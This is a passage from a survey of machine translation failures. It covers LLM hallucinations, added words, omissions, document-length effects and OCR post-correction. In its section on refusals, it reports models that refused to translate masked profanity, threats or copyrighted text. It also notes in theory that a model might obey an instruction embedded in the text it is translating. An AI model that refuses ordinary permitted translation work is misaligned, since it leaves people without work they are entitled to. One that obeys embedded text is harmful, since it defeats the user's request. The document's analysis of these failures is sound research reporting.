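The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. For example, if the contributions of three source words are in the proportions 8:1:1 at one step and 1:8:1 at the next, the cosine is 0.26. If they stay at 8:1:1, the cosine is 1, even though the source's total share may be the same in both cases. On the real data, staticity was higher in hallucinations by 3.2 standard deviations when the output was repetitive and by 2.2 when it was fluent.

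The pattern also held on natural text. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector on these measurements, and it was much worse at recognising natural hallucinations without the staticity scores. Removing the other source measurements barely affected how well it ranked hallucinations above other output. The marker that ends the source sentence contributed 10.8% of the source's influence in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations, which contradicts several researchers' earlier view that a hallucinating network fixes its attention on that marker.

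The total source contribution may still matter in some cases. SMaLL100 drew more on the source than the M2M-100 models and hallucinated far less in languages with little data. However, Guerreiro and colleagues identified detached output partly by its low source contribution, so their method produced some of this link. SMaLL100 also differs from its teacher in several ways, including a shallower decoder and a training set that gives every language pair equal weight. Xu and colleagues compared totals only for altered sentences in one language pair. A fixed pattern of influence is a symptom, and their experiment does not establish what makes the network get stuck.

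### ChatGPT and the multilingual networks

Guerreiro and colleagues included the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in one part of their study, which tested how systems translate altered sentences. They altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising words at random or adding a common token at the start, then had the systems translate them into 31 languages. For each language, they used at most about 400 sentences that all the systems had translated well before they were altered.

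ChatGPT's average rate was 0.06% for languages with little training data, 0.18% for those with a moderate amount and zero for the rest. For the largest M2M-100 model, the rates were 0.30%, 0.02% and zero. These rates reflect at most a few cases per language, too few to rank the systems. Some of the difference may also come from the decoding settings, since ChatGPT sampled its tokens partly at random while the NMT networks searched for the most probable translation.

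NMT networks frequently got stuck repeating characters, which ChatGPT never did in this test. ChatGPT's failures were mostly text in the wrong language, extra text, or attempts that produced no translation. When asked to translate a sentence into Vietnamese, it once replied in Vietnamese that it could not do so because the sentence was in English. In another case, it wrote out the request itself in Lithuanian, quoted the English sentence with the researchers' misspellings corrected, and left the space for the translation empty.

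An NMT network cannot fail in this way because it never receives a request, whereas a language model has to work out which part of its input to translate. The older kind of failure, in which the output is unrelated to the source, had not disappeared either. In one case as extreme as any from M2M-100, an English sentence about the everyday use of Italian and the ceremonial use of Latin was translated into Croatian as a remark about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance.

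Most of ChatGPT's hallucinations disappeared when the researchers asked it to translate the text again. The researchers did not measure how often it hallucinated on unaltered text, because their test for output detached from the source text requires access to a model's internal calculations.

### HalloMTBench

By 2025, language models almost never failed on the test sets that researchers had built from the hallucinations of neural machine translation (NMT) systems. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, therefore built a new test set, HalloMTBench, from language models' own failures. They define hallucination broadly, as any departure from the source or from the instruction to translate, and divide it into four types.

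| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Untranslated | asked for Chinese, the model tidied up a chatty English message and left it in English |
| Wrong language | asked for Japanese, the model wrote Chinese |
| Extraneous addition | "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" became, in Chinese, a purchase on the shopping site Tmall |
| Repetition | after a correct translation of a hotel description, one Chinese character repeated over and over |

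Only the third type is invented content in the ordinary sense. The Tmall example illustrates the effect of a language prior, since Tmall is a likely place for a Chinese speaker to buy a gadget.

To find hallucinated translations, Wu and colleagues took about 4 million English texts and had four models translate each one into one of 11 languages. The models were Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three other models then judged the 16 million translations. Five professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of the judges had flagged, and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

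That gives a rough idea of how often these models failed:

$$\frac{5{,}435}{16{,}280{,}000} \approx 0.033\%,$$

or about 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be higher, because the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type. But they measured this on the confirmed hallucinations, all of which had already passed the judges once. High agreement on those cases reveals nothing about the ones the judges missed. The judges' prompt for additions also asked about specific factual information, so a stray adjective would probably not have counted.

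The rate also varied by language and source length. Among about 1.5 million translations per language, the linguists confirmed 1,025 hallucinations in Portuguese (about 0.07%) and 51 in Chinese (about 0.003%). Sources shorter than 50 characters had the highest rate, about 0.24%. The rate was lowest for sources of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

Some of the short cases may be less serious than the label suggests. When models used the wrong language, it was usually a close relative of the right one, such as Spanish for Portuguese, or one with a shared script, such as Chinese for Japanese. The judges had to identify the language from the output alone, which is difficult when the output is only a few words long. The paper's example is a heading about small arms with two dates. The Chinese output uses a term and a date format that are also normal in Japanese, so little apart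 from the punctuation shows that it is Chinese.

The four models failed in different ways. Additions made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations. A similar share of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were translations into the wrong language, so the judges detected invented facts from these two models at a rate well below 3 in 10,000.

### A test made of known failures

Wu and colleagues then gave the English sources of the 5,435 cases to 17 models. Most hallucinated on 33% to 58% of them. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 33.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model specialised for translation, had by far the highest, at 84.0%.

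The test is useful for comparing models under difficult conditions, as a set of smudged pages would be for OCR. Every source was included because at least one of the four original models had already failed on it, so these rates don't estimate how often a model hallucinates on ordinary sentences. A model that hallucinates on a third of the test sentences might do so on one in several thousand others.

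The comparison between models has two weaknesses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the three best models, were also two of the three judges, and a model may be less likely to notice errors in its own output. The test also put the models that supplied the original failures at a disadvantage, because it was built from their errors and not those of the other 13. GPT-4o-mini ranked first even though it was one of the disadvantaged models. The small differences among the top three mean very little, but the gap between them and Seed-X-PPO-7B is far too large for these problems to explain.

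Wu and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes language mixing worse. They cite DeepSeek-R1, which had an 87.9% failure rate involving Vietnamese, unlike its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The claim is plausible, but the evidence comes from few models. All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Small additions and good translation

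Vasileva and Sim use the neutral term "overgeneration" for any extra text that language models add to translations, and they sort it by how far it departs from the source. They found additions of a word or two the hardest to detect.

Oscillatory overgeneration is the familiar loop in which a model repeats the same text. In one example, the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") appears more than a hundred times. In detached overgeneration, all or nearly all of the output has no basis in the source. Partially detached output contains a translation along with a block of other text, such as "Certainly!" and an announcement that the translation follows. Minimally detached output is a fluent and largely correct translation with a couple of words added.

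Vasileva and Sim's main example of minimal detachment is an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The sentence doesn't name the country, but in the Dutch translation the programme becomes North Korea's. This might be true if the sentence came from a news article about North Korea, but the sentence alone would fit other countries. They point out that the addition could be politically insensitive in some contexts. A reader of the Dutch would have no reason to suspect that the translator had added the country's name.

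Other additions in their data sound like advertising. A balcony with a view of the sea became one with a "breathtaking" view in Italian, and a large colour screen became large and bright. Such words are common in descriptions of hotels and gadgets. They do little harm in a brochure, but "bright" could be a false claim in a product specification.

Human translators add words too, often for good reason. The technical term is explicitation: making something explicit that readers of the original would have understood without help. Vasileva and Sim found several examples from newer models:

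- "NSW government architect" became the architect of the government of New South Wales.
- A hospital "A&E" became "pronto soccorso", the Italian term for an emergency department.
- "Biden's DOJ" became Biden's Department of Justice.
- "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

The first three add words but no information, since the abbreviations already mean what the translations spell out. "Al's shop" is less certain, because Al's could be a bar, a garage or Al's house, and only the surrounding text can show which. In the North Korean example, the model has also filled in something that the English leaves to context. Such an addition is a choice that a good translator might make if the context supports it, but it is a hallucination if the model guessed, even if the guess is right.

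It is hard to tell from a single sentence whether a translation contains invented content. A model translating a whole article may have found the country's name two paragraphs earlier, but someone checking only the sentence would call it an invention. Whether an addition is acceptable also depends on what the client wants. A tourist site may welcome an explanation that a court would reject in a witness statement. Even a model that writes well can't properly decide whether to add one if it has no information about the readers or the purpose.

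Vasileva and Sim studied 197 English-Italian segments, translated by models from 2023, that translators had commented on. Of these, 22 contained an overgeneration, but they don't estimate how often minimal additions naturally occur. They also tested software for finding such additions, which wrongly flagged 59 segments in this set. Only three of those were strictly explicitation, and most of the rest involved failures to match words across the two languages or differences in phrasing. For instance, "Keeping our fingers crossed" became "we keep our fingers crossed and hope", and the researchers were unsure whether "and hope" counted as an addition.

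### Refusals and confused instructions

Language models can also refuse to translate. Vasileva and Sim looked for overgenerations in the published output of WMT24 systems, checking the translations from English into Chinese, Japanese and Russian that had the lowest human scores. They found 54, most of which were refusals or explanations of the translation. The stated reasons for refusing were vulgar language, threats and copyright.

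One refusal involved a frustrated user who could not get a file to "****ing open". Although the profanity was already partly masked, the model apologised, said it was not comfortable translating the phrase and offered to work on a politer version. Such a refusal would be a serious nuisance for court interpreters or content moderators, who need the profanity translated. It is still safer than a fluent translation that leaves the profanity out, because the user can see that something went wrong.

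In another case, the whole source text was "1/3". The model explained that a fraction needs no translation, then offered a Japanese version in case the user wanted one. This reply is helpful in a conversation, but when a program inserts translations into a spreadsheet or web page without anyone reading them, the explanation ends up in the finished product.

Conversely, a language model could in principle mistake the text it is meant to translate for a request. It might answer a customer's question instead of translating it, or obey an instruction such as "summarise the following report in two sentences". An NMT network has only one task, so it translates a question like any other sentence. Neither HalloMTBench nor Vasileva and Sim's study has a category for sources that a model answered or obeyed, so their counts do not show how common this is.

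In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for what triggers translation inside a small model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity of each layer of a network into thousands of separate signals, called features. They found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of English-Chinese translation prompts. Most had inconsistent effects, and the researchers kept 45 that pushed the model in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence.

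They then changed the strength of these features, for example by doubling a single one, and counted hallucinations, including text in the wrong language, empty output and refusals.

| English into | Normal | Feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

Switching off the most consistent features in one late layer raised the English-Chinese rate by 48 percentage points. Because the researchers intervened on the features directly, this is better evidence of a cause than the correlations from NMT. It suggests that many of this model's failures occurred because it didn't start the task, even though it was capable of doing it. The researchers found the features using only Chinese examples, so the features seem to represent translation in general.

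Turning up the feature had the side effect of making the model more often write introductory words announcing a translation, which Vasileva and Sim would count as partially detached output. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model but not on Llama models. The 2-billion-parameter model fails on a fifth of its Chinese translations, so it is much weaker than the systems that win competitions.

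### Average quality and rare inventions

The best evidence on overall quality comes from WMT, the annual machine translation conference. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators compared systems in 16 language pairs on texts that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty. For most pairs, the evaluators marked minor and major errors, then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

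Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs and did at least as well as the human translation in 10. Human translations were available for 15 pairs and were in the top group for only 6. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the professional translators did not check their work as thoroughly as they would for a court or a publisher, and that evaluators may have had stylistic preferences.

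Three of the pairs also included NLLB, a conventional NMT network released in 2022.

| English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 75.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 24.1 |

The gap is very large, although the passages were about 100 words or longer, which favours systems that can handle more than a sentence. For most purposes, going back to NMT to avoid a language model's occasional invented content would not be worthwhile.

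Language models still had trouble writing in the requested language. Some copied large parts of the English source into their output, and others mixed Hindi into Marathi or answered requests for Maasai in Swahili. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised translation model, came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human evaluators gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. This was probably because it wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as many systems did, and the automatic scores barely penalised this.

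Some alarms were false. The organisers' language detector flagged Latin-script Serbian from 13 systems, mostly because it misidentified the text as Croatian or Bosnian. It identified the same text as Serbian after conversion to Cyrillic.

Errors in the source also remained a problem. Transcribed speech was generally the hardest material, probably because the transcripts contained speech recognition errors. For Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. The scores don't show whether systems invented content in response to the errors, as NMT networks did with misspelled sentences, or translated the errors faithfully.

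WMT (2026) planned to have people compare systems more directly in 2026 and to test whether the systems follow added instructions, for example about formality or terminology. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked that year's entries automatically and again placed strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 near the top. Machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. These ranks reflect a program's preferences, and its developers say that interpreting them requires human judgments.

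Even a perfect human evaluation would say little about rare inventions. The WMT25 test set had about 3,250 English sentences for each target language, and the organisers selected roughly half of the material for human evaluation. At HalloMTBench's rate of 3 in 10,000, a system would be expected to hallucinate on

$$1{,}600 \times 0.00033 \approx 0.5$$

of those sentences, so most systems of that standard would get through the test without doing it once. The effect on the average would be tiny in any case. If one translation in 3,000 scored zero instead of 100, the average would fall by 0.03 points, and the leading systems in these rankings are often a full point apart. A system could therefore win the competition while inventing content several times as often as the runner-up.

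## Omissions in translation

Omissions are harder for a reader to detect than invented details, which appear in the translation and might be questioned. If a model drops a sentence and the sentences on either side still fit together, someone who reads only the translation can't tell that anything is missing.

The annotation guide in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) has annotators mark additions only in the translation and omissions only in the source. To find an omission, a reviewer has to check whether each part of the source has a counterpart in the translation.

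Examples in *ACES* (2022), a set of test cases for automatic translation scores, show that an omission can be hard to notice from the translation alone. A program creates these examples by removing a phrase from the source and translating what remains. In one, a list of holiday ideas includes a cruise "to interesting cities on the Danube". Without those words, the list still includes a cruise and the sentence reads just as well.

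### Dropped words, dropped sentences and cut-off endings

The smallest omissions can do the most harm. Suppose a German manual has the instruction "Das Ventil nicht öffnen, solange die Pumpe läuft".

| English output | Missing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do not open the valve while the pump is running. | nothing | correct |
| Open the valve while the pump is running. | "nicht" (not) | reverses the instruction |
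| Do not open the valve. | the condition | forbids something that is safe when the pump is off |

All three outputs are good English, but a mechanic who followed the second would open the valve at the wrong time. It omits only one of the eight words in the German, so its length would not reveal the omission either.

A dropped sentence shortens the text more than a dropped word, but readers may notice it only if a later passage refers back to it. Output that reaches a token limit often stops mid-sentence, and software can detect the cutoff, as in transcription. If the model ends the translation early on its own, there is no such sign.

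Missing words aren't always errors, since human translators also condense, for example by turning "each and every applicant" into "all applicants". *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations* describes an early program that looked for gaps in existing translations. Some of the gaps it found were real omissions, including one of more than 450 characters. The rest were either researchers' mistakes in matching the two texts or passages that the translator had rendered non-literally. A program that measures only the amount of text can't distinguish these cases. Dropping "up to" from "up to 20 mg" turns a maximum dose into a fixed one, which is a more serious change than losing the emphasis of "each and every".

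### Why beam search favours short translations

Conventional neural machine translation (NMT) has a well-known tendency to stop too soon, and part of it comes from the search for the best translation. NMT systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step, extends all of them, and finally returns the finished one with the highest score. The basic score is the logarithm of the translation's probability,

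$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

No term in this sum can be positive, because no probability exceeds 1. Each additional token therefore lowers the score or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a full translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, followed by an end marker with a probability of 1. Halfway through, the network gives the end marker a probability of 0.2. The two candidates then have these probabilities:

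$$\text{full: } 0.8^{20} \approx 0.012, \qquad \text{half: } 0.8^{10} \times 0.2 \approx 0.021.$$

Beam search outputs the half translation, even though the network assigned stopping there only a quarter of the probability of continuing. A program that took the most probable token at each step would have continued to the end. Beam search keeps the half translation as a finished candidate, while each further token lowers the total probability of the full translation until it falls below that of the half. A wider beam can make this worse because it keeps more of the unlikely early endings.

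The usual correction divides the score by a power of the length:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the score is uncorrected. With $\alpha = 1$ it is an average per token, and in the example the full translation scores higher, at −0.21 against −0.35, counting the end markers. Developers tune $\alpha$ on sample translations, since too strong a correction favors padded translations. Another option is to add a fixed bonus for every token. Both corrections depend only on length, so a translation could omit words and make up the length elsewhere. A coverage penalty is more specific. It lowers the score when some source words have received little attention during decoding, although attention is an imperfect sign that the network has translated a word.

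Weak networks also produce short output for other reasons. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) found that output from mT5-small, an encoder-decoder network fine-tuned for translation, was too short in 48% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the larger mT5-large. General language models given a few example translations in the prompt made almost no length errors.

Language models do not seem especially prone to omission when translating individual sentences. In *A Paradigm Shift* (2023), for example, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards, made 417 omissions compared with 484 for Google Translate, although it made about 50% more mistranslations.

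### Long inputs, limited outputs

Language models usually write one translation token by token and do not compare finished candidates, so they largely avoid beam search's bias toward short translations. But people give them whole documents, and they can also omit text for reasons related to this.

The simplest cause of omissions is a limit on output length. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, cite Qwen-2.5, which accepts 131,072 tokens of input but generates at most 8,192. A 20,000-token report easily fits into the input, but if the translation needs as many tokens as the source, the model has to stop 41% of the way through.

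Raising the token limit does not solve the problem, because longer texts can still reach the new limit. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) describes a related task in which the model matches classical texts to their English translations and has to reproduce the whole English text. One request for a complete Buddhist discourse used its entire limit of 65,536 tokens.

A model may also stop well before its limit. *When Do Agents Help?* cites earlier research showing that later sentences in a document get worse translations than earlier ones, and that the length a model can reliably write depends on the lengths of its fine-tuning examples. A model fine-tuned mostly on short answers has had little training in writing thirty pages. Many training examples also pair a long document with a much shorter text about it, so a model might begin with a full translation and gradually start to condense. This explanation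 is plausible but hard to test from the output alone, because a summary and a translation with gaps can look much the same.

A model could also lose its place when translating repetitive text, as it can when transcribing a contract with similar clauses. Religious texts with refrains should be especially difficult.

Leading models of 2026 still omit text when translating. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) translate 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, parts of which are highly formulaic. Three other language models judged the 1,203 translations that differed most from published human ones. Omission or truncation was among the main kinds of major error.

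However, the study is not good evidence that repetition caused the omissions, because Metzger and colleagues had removed near-duplicate passages beforehand. The typical passage was also only 34 words long, but the models translated roughly 15 passages per request, in batches of about 3,000 source tokens.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that length matters. They matched the sentences of long translations to their sources and counted the unmatched sentences in each. In many models with downloadable weights, both source sentences left untranslated and translated sentences with no basis in the source increased sharply as the input got longer. These models could not properly translate documents of the length their developers advertised.

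### Translating a document whole or in pieces

If long outputs cause omissions, an obvious remedy is to ask for shorter ones. Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, compared four ways of translating the documents from the 2024 WMT competition:

- **Single-turn:** the model receives the whole document and translates it in one reply.
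- **Segment-level:** the model translates each segment, usually a paragraph, in a separate request with no memory of the others.
- **Multi-turn:** the model translates one segment per reply, within a conversation that contains the earlier segments and their translations.
- **Source-primed multi-turn:** the same, except that the conversation starts with the whole source document.

For the ten longest documents, single-turn translations were clearly shorter than the human reference translations. Segment-level and multi-turn translation both reduced the gap. Hu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of omission. Some of it could instead come from condensed wording, but the same model would then have to condense more when translating a document whole than when translating it in parts, which is hardly better for the user.

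A drawback of segment-level translation is that a segment may be ambiguous by itself. "It is empty" needs a masculine or feminine pronoun in French, depending on the noun that "it" refers to, and that noun may be in the previous paragraph. The table shows BLEU scores for whole documents, here on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts without example translations.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
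|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 20.83 | 20.68 | 31.98 |
| Segment-level | 18.72 | 21.65 | 31.82 |
| Multi-turn | 20.37 | 22.85 | 31.74 |
| Source-primed multi-turn | 21.46 | 23.22 | 32.51 |

Plain multi-turn translation scored below single-turn for two of the three models, although Hu and colleagues write that all the multi-turn methods beat both alternatives. Only the source-primed version was best for all three, and its lead for GPT-4o-mini was about half a point. These scores are averages over documents of all lengths, most of which were probably short enough to translate in one go, so the scores understate the benefit for long documents. The models are also small and now old.

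Whether context helps depends on the text. When Llama-3.1-8B was given example translations in the prompt, multi-turn translation scored 4.16 points higher than segment-level translation on Czech school exercises, whose segments are short and often unclear in isolation. It scored 1.96 points lower on social media posts.

Multi-turn translation keeps each reply short, but the input grows with every segment because it includes the earlier conversation. A book-length conversation may therefore run into the problems of long inputs again.

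Splitting also doesn't prevent small omissions. Professional translators marked errors in the 2024 entries to the WMT competition, where the standard approach was to translate each segment separately. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) calculates how much text they marked as omitted in two language pairs, English–German and Japanese–Chinese. It was 0.2% of characters, excluding punctuation, in one pair and 1.1% in the other. In a 10,000-character document, this would be 20 to 110 characters, or a couple of words to a full sentence. The figures combine strong and weak systems, and they don't measure how much text a model loses when it translates a long document whole.

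### When the length is chosen in advance

Most translation models set the length of a translation as they generate it. Masked diffusion models instead start with a fixed number of empty slots and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. If there are too few slots, the translation has to leave out part of the source text.

A simple way to choose the number of output slots is to multiply the length of the source by a typical ratio for the language pair. *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (Zhan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a ratio of 0.8 for English to Chinese. This ratio gave five slots for the instruction "Tap Reset Now.", and the Chinese output contained only a word for the time, with no instruction to tap anything. With six slots, the same model included the verb.

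Their alternative, Entropy-Valley, chooses a length for each sentence. It tries up to five lengths and runs the network once on the empty slots for each. It then picks the length at which the network's predictions are most certain on average:

$$L^{*} = \arg\min_{L} \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} H(p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's prediction for slot $i$, and $H$ is its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The sum leaves out the last slot, which is reserved for the end marker.

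Zhan and colleagues checked whether translations kept the numbers and placeholders in the source text. Placeholders are codes such as "#PRS_ORG#" that stand in for a name and should appear unchanged in the output.

| Retained in the translation | Fixed ratio | Entropy-Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders, English to Chinese | 66.9% | 89.1% |
| Numbers, English to Chinese | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| Placeholders, Chinese to English | 96.6% | 99.5% |
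| Numbers, Chinese to English | 80.7% | 82.6% |

The model and its training were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the choice of length. The gain for English-to-Chinese placeholders is large, though only 58 sentences contained any. The results for numbers are harder to interpret, because the test required exactly the same characters to appear in the translation. In Chinese, "3 million" is normally written as 300 units of ten thousand, so a correct translation would count as a loss.

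Longer output was not always better. For example, "Please give me a moment." has a very short Chinese equivalent, and Entropy-Valley's extra slot made the translation worse.

Three professional translators also compared the two methods on 100 Chinese-to-English sentences. By majority vote, they preferred Entropy-Valley for 45, the fixed ratio for 25 and neither for 30. They rated Entropy-Valley 0.50 points higher for how much of the meaning came through, but almost the same for fluency. This is consistent with missing content being the main fault of the shorter translations, since a sentence can lose content without becoming less fluent.

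### Checking and resuming a long translation

Splitting a document also makes failures easier to contain. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a deployed web service that translates long documents in parts of several paragraphs each and treats a part as finished only after it passes a series of checks.

The service holds back the first 64 characters of each reply. If they contain pieces of the prompt or too much untranslated source text, the service switches to another model without showing them to the user. Otherwise, the user sees the translation as the model writes it. When the reply ends, the service repeats the check for prompt and source text. It also checks whether the reply is empty, hit a length limit or content filter, or has large omissions.

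Yu added the omission check after a model returned one fluent paragraph for a 30-paragraph part of a document. The reply passed every check in place at the time because it was not empty and contained no source text. The user retried repeatedly with the same result, and the service saved 600 translated paragraphs for the 629-paragraph document.

The new check applies to parts with at least four blocks of text and 400 characters. It rejects a translation if

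$$\frac{\text{paragraphs in output}}{\text{paragraphs in source}} < 0.70 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{characters in output}}{\text{characters in source}} < 0.15.$$

Because both conditions must hold, the check detects only very large omissions. If a translation normally has about as many characters as its source, a model could drop 20 of 30 equally long paragraphs and still pass, since a third of the characters would remain. A single missing sentence would never trigger the check. The low threshold avoids false alarms for language pairs such as English and Chinese, where a complete translation can have far fewer characters than the original.

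If a connection breaks in the middle of a part, the service keeps the complete paragraphs. It may also keep complete sentences from the paragraph in progress, but it discards any unfinished sentence. The next model receives the rest of the source, with the retained translation as context. Parts that have already passed remain in the document, so if part 36 of 40 fails, the user keeps the first 35. The service tries each model at most once, within a time limit. If they all fail, it uses conventional machine translation and labels the result.

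Resuming a translation after a failed reply can cause omissions. In an early version, the service sometimes kept a sentence without identifying its paragraph, matched it to the wrong place in the source, and continued from there. The resulting text looked continuous but was missing a source sentence. The service now keeps individual sentences only when the paragraphs before them are matched. After a large omission, it keeps nothing from the failed reply, because the one surviving paragraph might be the last of the part rather than the first.

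Yu tested the rules on invented cases, including 14 outputs, all of which the checks classified as intended. These tests confirm that the program follows its rules, but they do not measure how many omissions it would catch in real translations.

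## Correcting and translating recognised text with a language model

Many systems translate scanned letters in three stages. An OCR program recognises the text, a language model corrects it, and a translation model translates the corrected version. Each later stage usually receives only the previous stage's text, so a misreading becomes part of the input to the stages that follow.

The correction stage is the riskiest. Without the page image, a language model has to judge a reading mainly by how plausible it is as language. If it replaces a garbled string with the wrong word, the error remains, but a reader would no longer notice it.

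### One surname through the chain

Suppose a typed German police report mentions a witness called Kretzner. A stain hides most of the "t", leaving a single vertical stroke.

| Stage | Text | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Der Zeuge Kretzner sah den Wagen | most of the "t" |
| Recognition | Der Zeuge Kre1zner sah den Wagen | the stain and the shape of the stroke |
| Correction | Der Zeuge Kreuzner sah den Wagen | the stray digit, which revealed a misreading |
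| Translation | The witness Kreuzner saw the car | the German wording |

A reader who saw "Kre1zner" would suspect a misreading and could check the page, where a single stroke fits a "t" better than a "u". If a language model changes the name to "Kreuzner", readers have no reason to check it, because it looks like an ordinary German surname. The character error rate (CER) stays the same, because the name has one wrong character both before and after correction.

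The corrector's choice may even be reasonable given what it receives. If $o$ is the OCR output and $c$ a candidate for the original text, then by Bayes' rule

$$p(c \mid o) \propto p(o \mid c)\, p(c).$$

Here $p(c)$ is the language prior and $p(o \mid c)$ is the probability that the OCR program would turn $c$ into $o$. Suppose the program misreads "t" as "1" ten times as often as it misreads "u" as "1", but the model assigns "Kreuzner" 50 times the probability of "Kretzner". The wrong name, "Kreuzner", is then five times as probable as the right one. The shape of the letter on the page might have reversed this result, but the formula includes only the OCR output.

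### When text-only correction helps

Studies of text-only correction have produced very different results. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on correcting the output of five OCR systems for 94 snippets from Swiss newspapers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced CER by 45% on average, while Qwen3 32B increased it by 2%. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller Qwen3-8B on Spanish works about the Visigoths and found that correction lowered overall accuracy for all five extraction methods.

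The best results come from a competition on English, French and German texts (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026, *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*). The winning entry, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, reduced the average error rate from 2.3% to 0.5%. This error rate differs slightly from CER and ignores capitals and punctuation. The table gives examples from all three studies.

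| Study | OCR system | Corrector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinidis and colleagues | EasyOCR | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| same | Google Document AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| same | Google Document AI | GPT-4o | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| same | Google Document AI | Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Gómez Rey and colleagues | Tesseract | Qwen3-8B | 10.9% | 21.2% |
| same | Marker | Qwen3-8B | 1.3% | 17.2% |
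| Ehrmann and colleagues, German books, blurred or otherwise degraded | Tesseract | winning team | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| same, no added degradation | Tesseract | winning team | 0.40% | 0.29% |

Correction helps more when the OCR is poor, because accurate text has few errors to fix and the model may introduce new ones. In the Spanish study, the model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". But spelling changes can't explain the worst result, where the CER of Marker's output on clean scans rose from 0.4% to 48%, so the model must have added or dropped a large amount of text. Gómez Rey and colleagues did find that it sometimes returned explanations instead of corrections.

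A program can remove some of this extra text. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) matched each corrected text against the OCR output and cut anything at the beginning or end that had no counterpart. On eighteenth-century English books, Llama-3.1-70B increased CER by 54% without this trimming and reduced it by 39% with it. The method can't remove a wrong name in the middle of a sentence.

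The benefit of correction also depends on the language. GPT-4o cut CER by 58% in the English books but by only 12% in old Finnish newspapers, and all six models with downloadable weights made the Finnish worse. These figures ignore some differences between old and modern spelling, such as the long "ſ" that English printers once used for "s". When Kanerva and colleagues counted those differences as errors, GPT-4o cut CER by only 35% in English and increased it by 10% in Finnish. A correction that helps people search an archive may therefore be unsuitable for a scholarly edition.

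Averages can also hide damage to individual passages. One competition entry, which used Qwen3-8B without further training, improved at least 59% of the French passages, but the overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so it must have damaged some of the others badly. The team's program rejected a correction only if its length was less than 35% or more than 280% of the input's, so it would have accepted a correction that dropped half a passage.

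The winners adapted their model much more thoroughly. They trained it on historical documents and on text with artificial errors that imitated real OCR confusions, which should give it a better estimate of $p(o \mid c)$. A checking step flagged suspicious corrections and the model retried them up to three times, which reduced the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%. This step can catch a rewritten sentence or a missing line, but it could not have established whether a witness was called Kretzner or Kreuzner, because the competition provided no page images.

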